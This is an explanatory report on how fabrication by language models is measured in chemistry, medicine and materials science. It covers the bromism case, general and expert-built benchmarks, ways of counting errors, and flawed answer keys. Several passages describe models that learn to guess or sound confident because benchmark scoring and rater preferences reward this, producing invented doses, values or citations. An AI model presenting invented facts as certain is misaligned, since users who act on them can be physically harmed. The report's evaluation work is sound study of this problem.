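# Measuring fabrication by language models in chemistry, medicine and materials science

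## What fabrication is and how it can cause physical harm

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce more text. Chemists, doctors, materials scientists and members of the public now ask these models for facts they intend to use, and some of the answers contain fabrications. A fabrication is content that a model presents as fact but has no basis in the world or in the source the user supplied, such as a compound, dose, trial or measured value that does not exist. Most papers use the broader term "hallucination" for any false or unsupported output. Measuring fabrication means finding out how often a model produces such content and what would happen if someone relied on it.

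*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his food with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), found advice only on cutting the sodium, and decided to cut the chloride instead. He arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the reference range is 7.3. Doctors diagnosed bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. He spent three weeks in hospital and was stable without medication two weeks after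 he left.

The doctors had no access to the chat log, so what ChatGPT wrote is unknown. They could only infer from the dates that the model was ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. The patient said he had read that bromide can replace chloride. The doctors wrote that this "likely" referred to other uses, such as cleaning, which seems to be their own inference. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

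404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* describes a similar result from August 2025. When a reporter asked ChatGPT the same question without context, it listed sodium bromide among the substitutes and then asked whether the reporter had a context in mind. When the reporter added "in food", ChatGPT instead listed seasonings such as MSG and liquid aminos. It never warned against eating sodium bromide.

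Later accounts are more definite than this evidence supports. Al-Sibai, in *Man Follows ChatGPT's Advice and Poisons Himself*, writes that the man asked ChatGPT for a good alternative to sodium chloride and that it recommended sodium bromide. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026) says the doctors asked how to remove chloride from the diet, but their own report describes a question that did not mention diet. The difference matters because bromide is a reasonable answer to a general question about chloride but a dangerous answer to one about diet.

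Newer chatbots seem to handle the question better. In October 2026, Illingworth tested four of them in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, and none repeated the error. Illingworth's remaining complaint was about what the answers left out.

### Four ways for an answer to be wrong

If the patient's account is right, the sentence he read was probably true, since bromide does replace chloride in many salts and uses. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical notice from 1871, even reported a New York physician's view that the compound suited epilepsy patients because it tastes much like common salt and could replace it on bread, butter and eggs. So the case that people most often cite for the dangers of chatbot chemistry was probably a true statement in the wrong context rather than a fabrication.

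A model asked about replacing salt would be fabricating if it recommended a salt under a name that no chemist has ever used, or supported its advice with a trial that nobody ran. If it described potassium chloride, a common salt substitute, as free of chloride, it would be making an ordinary mistake, since the substance is real but the statement about it is false. If it recommended potassium chloride without mentioning the danger to people with kidney disease, it would be omitting a fact that some readers need. If the bromide answer resembled the one the doctors got, it probably also omitted a warning that might have stopped the experiment.

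These kinds of error are worth separating because they need different checks. Searching a chemical database or an index of trials can expose an invented salt or study. A grader can catch the mistake about potassium chloride with a textbook. The statement that bromide can replace chloride would pass both checks, and only a grader who knows what the person meant to do with the information can mark it as dangerous. To find an omission, the grader needs a list, written beforehand, of what a good answer has to contain, because checking sentences one by one can't reveal what is missing.

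With numbers, fabrication is hard to tell from a mistake. If a model gives a melting point 40 degrees too high for a real compound, the figure may belong to a related compound, or the model may have made it up. The answer looks the same in both cases. Names are easier to judge, since a compound, a drug or a journal article either exists or does not.

Much of the medical literature does not make these distinctions. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any instance in which a model generates misleading medical content. Its examples include an invented drug, "Penmerol", and a recommendation of tetracycline for suspected Lyme disease in a woman 28 weeks pregnant. Tetracyclines treat Lyme disease, but amoxicillin is the safe choice in pregnancy, so the model recommended a real treatment for the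 wrong patient, the same kind of error as in the bromide case. A count that combines invented content with errors of this kind is a fair measure of how often a model's output is misleading, but a poor measure of how often it is invented. Combining them also makes studies hard to compare. A November 2026 scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not pool its 21 sources, partly because their definitions of hallucination differed.

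Another reason to count omissions separately is that they may do more harm than invented content. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu et al., 2025) tested model recommendations on consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists, and included a "do nothing" comparator to measure the harm of inaction. According to the summary in *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a benchmark that measured only invented content would have missed most of them.

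### From text to harm

A model's output can cause physical harm only indirectly, in four steps. The model produces a statement, a reader or a machine accepts it, someone acts on it, and the action affects a body, a flask or a furnace.

In the bromide case, the statement was plausible and the reader had studied nutrition at college. His education may have made him more likely to accept the statement, since he knew enough to form a theory about chloride but not enough to see the danger in it. Kim and colleagues point out that erroneous medical text often uses the right vocabulary and seems logically coherent, so experts are more likely than lay readers to catch the errors. He could easily act on the statement because sodium bromide was sold online.

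Bromide resembles chloride in size and charge, passes through the same channels in nerve cells and disturbs their signalling, as Live Science explains. With long exposure, it builds up in the body. The man probably made its effects worse without knowing it when he cut out ordinary salt, because doctors once restricted salt to strengthen the drug. *Salt Starvation in the Bromide Treatment of Epilepsy* (1902) summarises a paper in which the physician A. Pierce Clark told colleagues that cutting a patient's table salt allowed them to halve the dose of bromide.

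The man's blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, about 230 times the top of the reference range, but that range describes ordinary exposure and does not mark where poisoning begins. *Risks to human and animal health from the presence of bromide*, a European Food Safety Authority review, offers a better comparison. It includes infants whose doctors gave them potassium bromide for seizures, and who developed skin eruptions or other adverse effects at lower blood levels than his, between 890 and 1,230 milligrams per litre.

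The hospital's first laboratory result was also misleading. The electrode that measures chloride in blood also responds to large amounts of bromide, so it gave a falsely high chloride reading for a man who had avoided chloride for three months. A call to poison control and a dedicated bromide test corrected the error.

The same four steps apply in all three fields, usually with less at stake:

- In chemistry, suppose a model gives a student a procedure for making a fragrant ester and attributes it to a paper that does not exist. The student trusts the citation and heats the mixture for the invented two hours. The flask ends up holding mostly starting material.
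- In medicine, Kim and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a speech-to-text system added "Hyperactivated Antibiotics" to a speaker's account of a viral illness. If a doctor took that line for a real drug history and changed a prescription because of it, the patient might go without a medicine that would have helped.
- In materials science, suppose a model invents a firing temperature for a ceramic tile and a control program passes the number straight to the furnace. The tile slumps. No person read the figure, so nobody had a chance to doubt it.

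Usually, at least one of these steps doesn't happen. The student's supervisor may look for the paper, or the furnace may not allow a setting above its limit. An error rate therefore doesn't measure how often people are injured. A benchmark measures the first step, and sometimes includes a guess about the last, but provides little evidence of how often people accept an answer and act on it. Case reports start with an injury, so they don't show how many people read a similar answer and did nothing. Lawsuits provide even less evidence. In July 2026, the CBS News article *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reported on a suit alleging that the advice discouraged a man from seeking treatment, a claim that remains unproven. The discussion of risk covers more systematic reports of harm.

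### Why models supply detail they do not have

A language model can produce an answer even when it lacks the relevant fact, because it does not return nothing by default. Training adjusts the model until its output resembles the text it learned from, where a number usually follows a question about a boiling point.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this into a mathematical argument. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a 600-billion-parameter open model, for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task: given a statement, decide whether it is valid or an error, where half the test statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can serve as such a classifier if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a set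 threshold. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. The paper argues that δ is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each correct date has 364 incorrect alternatives, so the formula reduces to roughly twice the misclassification rate. Where a model cannot distinguish true statements from false ones, it will therefore also generate false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was correct.

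Models are most likely to get a fact wrong when it appears rarely in the training text and follows no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only the first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Much of chemistry is similar, since a yield or a melting point often appears in only one paper. But melting points, unlike birthdays, follow partial trends across related compounds, and a model can learn the trend without learning the value. That should make its errors smaller, but probably also harder to notice, because an invented figure will tend to fall in a believable range.

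None of this makes fabrication inevitable. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never fabricate, and developers train their models further after the first stage, often to reduce false answers. But some of that training works against this aim. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model that learns from their ratings can therefore learn to sound confident. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) counters the more pessimistic theories with evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. If so, part of the problem is that the models' answers do not reflect those signals.

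### Terms that recur in the tests

Chemists who test models often ask for molecules in SMILES, a notation that encodes a molecule's atoms and bonds as a line of text (ethanol is CCO). Software can check whether the text describes a chemically possible molecule, but a possible molecule may never have been made. Reaction conditions are the reagents, solvent, temperature, time and amounts a chemist uses to run a reaction. A safety data sheet is the standard document that lists a chemical product's hazards, protective measures and first aid.

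Long answers need a different kind of grading from answers that are a single number or structure. They can be graded with a rubric, which is a list of criteria that are each worth points, such as "warns against eating the compound". The grader may be an expert or a model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Retrieval means searching for documents and giving them to a model or judge before it answers. Kim and colleagues found that retrieval can reduce medical hallucinations but does not remove them.

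Abstention is an answer in which the model says it does not know or declines to guess. Hedged answers make abstention harder to score. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) instructs its model judge to count any specific value as a hallucination, even if the value is hedged or might be correct, so "I am not sure, but perhaps 45 °C" counts as one. This rule suits questions whose answer the model has no way of knowing. On other questions, it would penalize the kind of honest estimate a chemist might give. General benchmarks usually have the opposite problem, because their scoring rewards guessing.

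## Why general factual benchmarks miss these errors

Most of the hallucination rates that developers and journalists quote come from general benchmarks, which test models on many subjects. Evaluators in chemistry or medicine usually see these rates first. They are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to whether a model will invent a dose or a firing temperature.

### How the main tests work

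*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI designed to have one indisputable answer each. A typical question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Human trainers wrote the questions while looking at answers from four OpenAI models, and kept a question only if at least one of the four got it wrong. A second trainer then answered each question independently, and the team discarded it if the two trainers disagreed. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. In the original run, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and declined 35.0%.

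Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google later cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) by removing faulty reference answers and thinning out near-duplicates, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly from memory. When they allowed models to search, scores were nearly perfect.

In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination more narrowly, as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text the user supplied. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so the benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in. For each run, software writes 5,000 new short questions from Wikipedia pages, so a model is unlikely to have memorised them. GPT-4o declined 4% of these and got 45% of the rest wrong. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, declined 57%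 and got 27% of the rest wrong. HalluLens also tests long answers and responses to questions about things that do not exist. GPT-4o described 42% of those things as if they were real.

Under this definition, a model that repeated the 1871 notice's medical advice today, to sprinkle sodium bromide on bread and butter, would not be hallucinating if the notice was in its training text. Bang and colleagues accept this because they treat factual accuracy as a separate problem that needs its own tests.

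Conversations are harder to score than single questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. GPT-5-mini wrote the 250 medical questions from published guidelines, in the style of a written exam; one is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. Another model then plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. A model judge looks up the sources, reading the full text where it can, and counts a claim as hallucinated if the citation is wrong or the source does not support the claim.

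On the medical questions, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 85.6% of claims without web search and 29.2% with it. The rate for GPT-5.2 in thinking mode fell from 74.0% to 48.8% with web search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* contrasted the overall results with a claim by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that language models no longer hallucinate.

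A true statement counts as hallucinated if the cited guideline does not contain it, so the figures do not mean that 86% of Claude's medical statements were false. The main check on the judge was also small, covering about 120 claims labelled by two postgraduate students, all from the research questions. The judge agreed with the students 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

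### What a hallucination rate of 59% means

The best-known rates in late 2026 come from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 difficult questions in six domains, including health and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Models work without search, and the instructions tell them that it is better to admit ignorance than to give a wrong answer. A model judge sorts the responses into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate is then:

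hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all answers that were not correct. It leaves out correct answers, so it describes how a model behaves when it fails to give the right answer, and a model that is usually right can still have a high rate.

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that lets the model reason longest. In a late October post titled *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the firm had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort. In the same post, it reported rates for two Google models at high effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

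To see what such rates imply, suppose that Model A answers 80% of questions correctly and has a rate of 59%, while Model B answers 50% correctly and has a rate of 11%. These accuracies are hypothetical, and the example ignores partially correct answers. Model A misses 20% of the questions, so its wrong answers make up 0.20 × 0.59 = 11.8% of the total. Model B misses half, so its wrong answers make up 0.50 × 0.11 = 5.5%. Over 1,000 questions, the results would be:

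| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong | 118 | 55 |
| Declined | 82 | 445 |
| Hallucination rate | 59% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 11.8% | 5.5% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 12.9% | 9.9% |

The rates differ by a factor of five, but among the answers the models actually give, 13% of Model A's are wrong and 10% of Model B's. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Jackson and colleagues also publish an index that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Model A scores 68 on it and Model B scores 45. If the index subtracted five points for each wrong answer, Model B would score higher.

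A model can also get a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer correctly, even if it can answer very few. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in about September 2026, at 1%, presumably because it declined almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

Rates from different tests are even harder to compare. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours, according to archived copies of its announcement that Fortune (2026) examined. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the same model at 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies could be right, because a rate that covers only the hard questions a model failed to answer correctly will be far higher than one that covers all its answers, or answers to easier questions. Even the 51% and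 the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra may not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis has moved to a version of its test with 3,000 questions.

These numbers don't measure how dangerous the wrong answers are. Model A's 118 errors might all be founding dates of journals, while Model B's 55 might include ten doses that are ten times too high. The reverse is equally possible, and the table would look the same in either case.

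### Where dangerous errors escape

General benchmarks mostly test single facts, while people who act on an answer often need a whole procedure. Suppose a student asks how to make a fragrant ester, and the answer contains ten values for amounts, temperatures and times. If the model gets each value right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time. Even ten correct values may not make a working procedure, because the temperature may come from one published method and the heating time from another. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones.

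Many SimpleQA answers are also easy to find on the web, and Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions. According to Fan and colleagues, GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 95.1% with search, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the questions are faulty. By contrast, the firing schedule for an unusual ceramic may appear only in a table in one paper's PDF. HalluHard's research questions are closer to that situation. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong in 7.0% of claims, but in 29.5% the source did not support what the model had written. For GPT-5.2 in thinking mode, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Checking only that the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

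Models can struggle with obscure facts even in short questions. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and some about real but little-known ones. The models were more likely to decline to answer when the subject was invented and to guess when it was real but obscure, perhaps because they had seen traces of the real ones in training. Most compounds in the chemical literature are also real but obscure.

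Another problem is that every error has the same weight. One SimpleQA question asks for the date on which a Carrie Underwood album was certified gold. A wrong date there lowers the score by exactly as much as a wrong maximum dose of paracetamol would. Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm, but call this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. That is a good objection for a test that covers everything from pop music to law. It is much weaker for a test of, say, children's doses, where a panel of paediatricians could agree on which errors would injure a child. (Severity weights come up again in the discussion of risk.)

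These tests don't grade numbers carefully enough. The original SimpleQA instructions require a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, yet one of their examples accepts 1.75 metres for a height of 1.73. Haas and colleagues replaced this rule with explicit ranges that depend mainly on the size of the number. Small counts must be exact, numbers up to about 10,000 may be off by roughly 1%, and larger ones by roughly 5%. These ranges work for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle, but they would fail for temperatures. Water boils at 100 °C, or 373 kelvin, and 1% of that is one degree in Celsius but almost four in kelvin. A grader who applied the rule would therefore reject 103 °C but accept 376 kelvin, which is the same temperature.

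A chemist or doctor would set the tolerance according to the consequences of an error. Ten degrees may make no difference to a simple extraction, while a shift of half a pH unit in a patient's blood is an emergency. SimpleQA excludes questions that don't specify a unit, which makes grading easier but means that the model rarely has to choose one. Confusing micrograms with milligrams changes a dose by a factor of a thousand, but a general benchmark would count it as one wrong answer, the same as missing by 10%.

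Graders of short answers also ignore most of what surrounds the answer. SimpleQA Verified instructs its judge to disregard extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer. If a model correctly gave ethanol's boiling point as 78 °C but falsely added that the vapour does not burn, the judge should mark the response correct. AA-Omniscience has models give only the answer, so evaluators don't see what a model would add in ordinary use. A correct answer can also come with fabricated reasoning, a problem chemists have studied with molecules.

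Another reason is that these benchmarks leave out questions on which experts or sources disagree. Wei and colleagues kept only questions on which two trainers agreed, and Haas and colleagues removed numerical ones whose sources differed by more than 5%. These rules make grading more reliable, but they exclude legitimate disagreements. Published thermal conductivities for the same ceramic can differ by more than 5% because the samples differ in porosity, and treatment guidelines can differ between countries. A good answer explains the disagreement. A benchmark without such questions can't detect when a model confidently gives one figure instead, which may mislead the reader.

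### The incentive to guess

Scoring can also make models fabricate more, because developers train them to do well on benchmarks. If a correct answer earns one point and any other response earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. A model trained to score well on such tests will tend to supply a number when a chemist asks for a solubility that nobody has measured.

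SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but its summary score still rewards some guessing. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *n* questions not attempted, the score is:

F = 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains, on average, by answering when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold under the formula is in fact lower, because a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains from any guess that is more than 20% likely to be right.

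The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero, and a wrong answer costs *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence is above the threshold. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. The AA-Omniscience index subtracts one point, which implies a threshold of 50%. That may be reasonable for general knowledge, but few doctors would want a dose from a source that was 51% sure. In the example above, Models A and B would tie at a penalty of about 4.8 points, or a threshold of about 83%.

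Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas someone who asks for a drug dose usually can't test the answer.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra hallucination tests will change much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses. Artificial Analysis has since begun to count hallucination in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%, so a developer who wants to climb the ranking has some reason to discourage wrong guesses.

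### The case for tests built with experts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that general tests cannot adequately measure fabrication in specialist fields. Above all, they want experts involved from the start, because outsiders do not know which distinctions matter in a field. They also want developers to be able to repeat a test in-house as often as they like, because teams that can only measure progress on a public leaderboard end up tuning their models to it. They cite a 2015 contest in which one team submitted 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. Finally, they want the questions, code and scores to be public.

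Researchers collected answers to 64 questions about voting rules and medical diagnosis from experts and GPT-3.5 Turbo, then applied 12 automatic metrics. On the medical questions, the metrics scored the physician's answers as considerably more hallucinated than the model's. He had made many factual statements without citing a source, as doctors usually do when they talk to patients, and when the researchers pressed him for one, he cited medical school.

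This is good evidence against those metrics, but not evidence of how often the model fabricated. The study used one physician and an old model, and several of the metrics were meant to detect fiction. The order in which the researchers worked is a more useful lesson. They wrote the medical questions themselves and then brought in the physician to answer them, so nobody had decided beforehand what a good medical answer should contain or whether it needed a citation.

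If a benchmark's questions are public, developers can train models on them, even by accident. Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of their questions for this reason, and HalluLens generates new ones for each run. A chemistry benchmark could have a public method and a public sample of questions, with the rest kept private, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever held the private questions.

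Experts are also expensive. Norman and colleagues estimate that they cost several hundred dollars an hour, but argue that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that a good set of questions can remain useful after many models have been replaced. This argument is convincing for questions about boiling points, which do not change, but treatment guidelines do, so experts would have to be paid to revise a medical test regularly.

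On HalluHard's medical questions, the hallucination rate without web search fell from 95.3% for GPT-5-nano to 92.8% for GPT-5 and 72.7% for GPT-5.2. These rates are still very high, but they suggest that broad improvements in a model also reduce its errors in medicine. This weakens one of the reasons Norman and colleagues give for dismissing general benchmarks, which is that hallucination seems to get worse as models grow. However, Jackson and colleagues found that larger models know more facts but do not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Studies of clinical advice have tested whether special medical training helps further.

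General tests are also quick to run and use the same questions for every model. By contrast, the two students who checked HalluHard's judge needed about ten hours for ten responses, mostly because they had to understand the papers first. A hospital or small laboratory could not do that for every new model.

Some general tests cover relevant subjects. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best overall index, but Grok 4 led in health and science, so a hospital that looked only at the overall ranking would have missed the strongest model for its field. But each health question requires only one short answer, and Jackson and colleagues warn that the public sample is too small to give reliable results for a single domain. A laboratory can reasonably use such a benchmark to rule out weak models, but it would still have to test the rest on the procedures and hazards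 it works with.

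## Deciding what to count and what to check it against

A laboratory or hospital that builds its own test has to decide what counts as one error and which reference standard to check the answers against. Either choice can change the reported error rate severalfold, even if the model's answers stay the same.

### One invented claim, four error rates

Suppose a student asks a model how to make aspirin, a common exercise in teaching laboratories, and the answer contains twelve claims that a grader can check:

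| Step | Claims in the answer |
|---|---|
| Mix | (1) The starting materials are salicylic acid and acetic anhydride. (2) Use 2 grams of the acid. (3) Use 5 millilitres of the anhydride. (4) Add a few drops of phosphoric acid as a catalyst. |
| Heat | (5) Warm the mixture to 50–60 °C. (6) Keep it there for 15 minutes. |
| Stabilise | (7) Stir in a stabiliser, which the answer names. |
| Crystallise | (8) Add water to destroy leftover anhydride. (9) Cool the flask in ice. |
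| Purify | (10) Filter off the crystals. (11) Recrystallise them from ethanol and water. |
| Check | (12) The product melts at about 135 °C. |

All of this is standard except claim 7, whose stabiliser does not exist. This one fabrication gives an error rate of 100% if we count answers (one of one), 16.7% if we count steps (one of six) and 8.3% if we count claims (one of twelve). If a program copied the answer into a database record with eight fields, such as catalyst, additive and temperature, one of the eight fields (12.5%) would be wrong.

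The student needs the rate for whole answers, because she will follow the whole procedure and wants to know the chance that any of it is invented. But this rate treats an answer with one invention the same as an answer with ten. It also tends to rise with answer length, so it is a poor way to compare a terse model with a wordy one.

The rate per claim is better for comparing models and for finding which kinds of statement they get wrong, but true but useless statements lower it. If the model added twelve correct facts about the history of aspirin, the rate would fall to 4.2%, although the student would still be looking for the stabiliser. The rate also depends on how the grader splits sentences. Without those extra facts, counting the two starting materials as separate claims would make it one in thirteen, or 7.7%. Evaluators should therefore publish their splitting rule and the average number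 of claims per answer.

Readers can't work out the share of answers that contain an invented claim from the share of claims that are invented, or the reverse. If 100 answers contain 12 claims each and 100 of those 1,200 claims are invented, every answer could contain one invented claim, or nine answers could contain all of them. If the errors were independent, about 65 answers would contain at least one.

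For procedures, it makes sense to count steps and record which ones are faulty. A student who couldn't find the stabiliser might leave it out and still get aspirin, but a badly wrong temperature in the heating step could ruin everything after it. The rate per field is right when a program reads the answer, because a program that sets a furnace takes the number from one field and ignores the rest. None of these rates covers omissions, such as a missing warning that acetic anhydride burns skin and eyes.

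### What to check the answers against

Evaluators have five main kinds of reference standard:

| Standard | What it can establish | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A compound, trial or article has a record | Low, once the software exists | Records are missing, duplicated or wrong |
| Source document | A statement agrees with a particular text | Moderate, since someone must find and read the passage | The text is wrong, or readers disagree about what it implies |
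| Expert panel | A statement fits current knowledge and the user's situation | High | Experts disagree or share a mistake |
| Fact fixed by the design of the question | An answer matches what the tester built in | Low, after the design work | Other answers also fit |
| Physical experiment | A procedure works, or a value holds, under the conditions tried | Usually the highest | A run fails for some unrelated reason |

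Similarity scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text, are a poor substitute for any of these because one wrong digit barely changes the score.

A database search would quickly confirm aspirin's melting point and find nothing under the stabiliser's name. But finding nothing doesn't prove that a compound doesn't exist. Someone may have made it last month, a company may have kept it secret, or the database may list it under another name. Nor does finding a record prove that a compound has been made, because some chemical databases include structures that suppliers have offered to make but nobody has made. A missing record is therefore a good reason for a chemist to look further, but software shouldn't automatically record it as a fabrication.

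Reactions are harder to check than compounds because chemists rarely publish their failures. If a search finds no report of a reaction, chemists may never have tried it, or they may have tried it and failed. An experiment can help, but it only tests the conditions used. If the student's aspirin fails to form, the procedure may be wrong, or her flask may have been wet, since water destroys the anhydride. Even a successful experiment wouldn't show that a paper cited in the answer exists.

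Testers can avoid some of these problems by building the truth into the question, but they must then make sure only one answer fits. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. One problem asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and no agent solved it. The person who set it had the advantage of knowing which equation the curve came from, and Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues concede that the solution "involves some play on the terms in the prompt". A chemist could make the same mistake by calculating a molecule's NMR spectrum and asking a model to name the molecule. Mirror-image molecules have identical ordinary NMR spectra, so the model could name the mirror image and be marked wrong even though its answer fits the spectrum.

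### When the answer key is wrong

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from experts. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, audited the benchmark's chemistry and biology questions using human review and AI analysis. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, based on the published literature. One likely cause is that reviewers did not have to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse later released a vetted set of 149 questions.

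Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), who created the benchmark, responded with their own review in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough. They also pointed out that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are therefore hard to check in the literature. This is a fair objection to an audit that relies on published papers, but even 18% disagreement is a problem, because a model that sided with the dissenting experts would appear to have made something up.

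Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole benchmark. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions only corrected notation or the explanation, so the 73% of questions not accepted unchanged is not the share with wrong answers. They judged the question, answer and explanation separately. Among the chemistry items that failed the first check, 67.3% of the answers were valid but 70.3% of the explanations were not, so a grader who used those explanations to mark a model's reasoning would have penalized correct reasoning.

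One of the faulty chemistry questions, about a complex of three protein molecules and three lipid molecules, gave masses so inaccurate that it had no solution. With the right masses, the lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin, a fat found in cell membranes. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on the items whose question or answer changed.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, and the model's mistakes never match the key's. A grader will mark 14.5% of the model's answers wrong, made up of the 5% that are wrong and another 9.5% that are right. If the model improves to 99%, the measured error rate will fall only to 10.9%, and about nine in ten of the answers marked wrong will be right.

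Chandra and colleagues ran into this problem with *TheoPhysEval* in October 2026. GPT-6 Astra, with web search, gave the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems, but the organisers at first thought it had missed several more. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's answer. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to solve their problems, so the reference answers weren't fully independent of AI.

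In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine answers that had been marked wrong on six benchmarks. The physicists decided whether the model was wrong, the question or reference answer was faulty, or the grader had failed to recognise a correct answer. On three of the benchmarks, the model was wrong in only 4 of 152 cases.

On the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, correction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%, but it also cut the number of questions from 202 to 116. That is about 96 correct answers before and 91 after, so almost all of the rise came from having fewer questions. A benchmark on condensed matter theory provides better evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of its 50 questions. They repaired 29 of those, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, though some of the improvement may have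 come from clearer questions.

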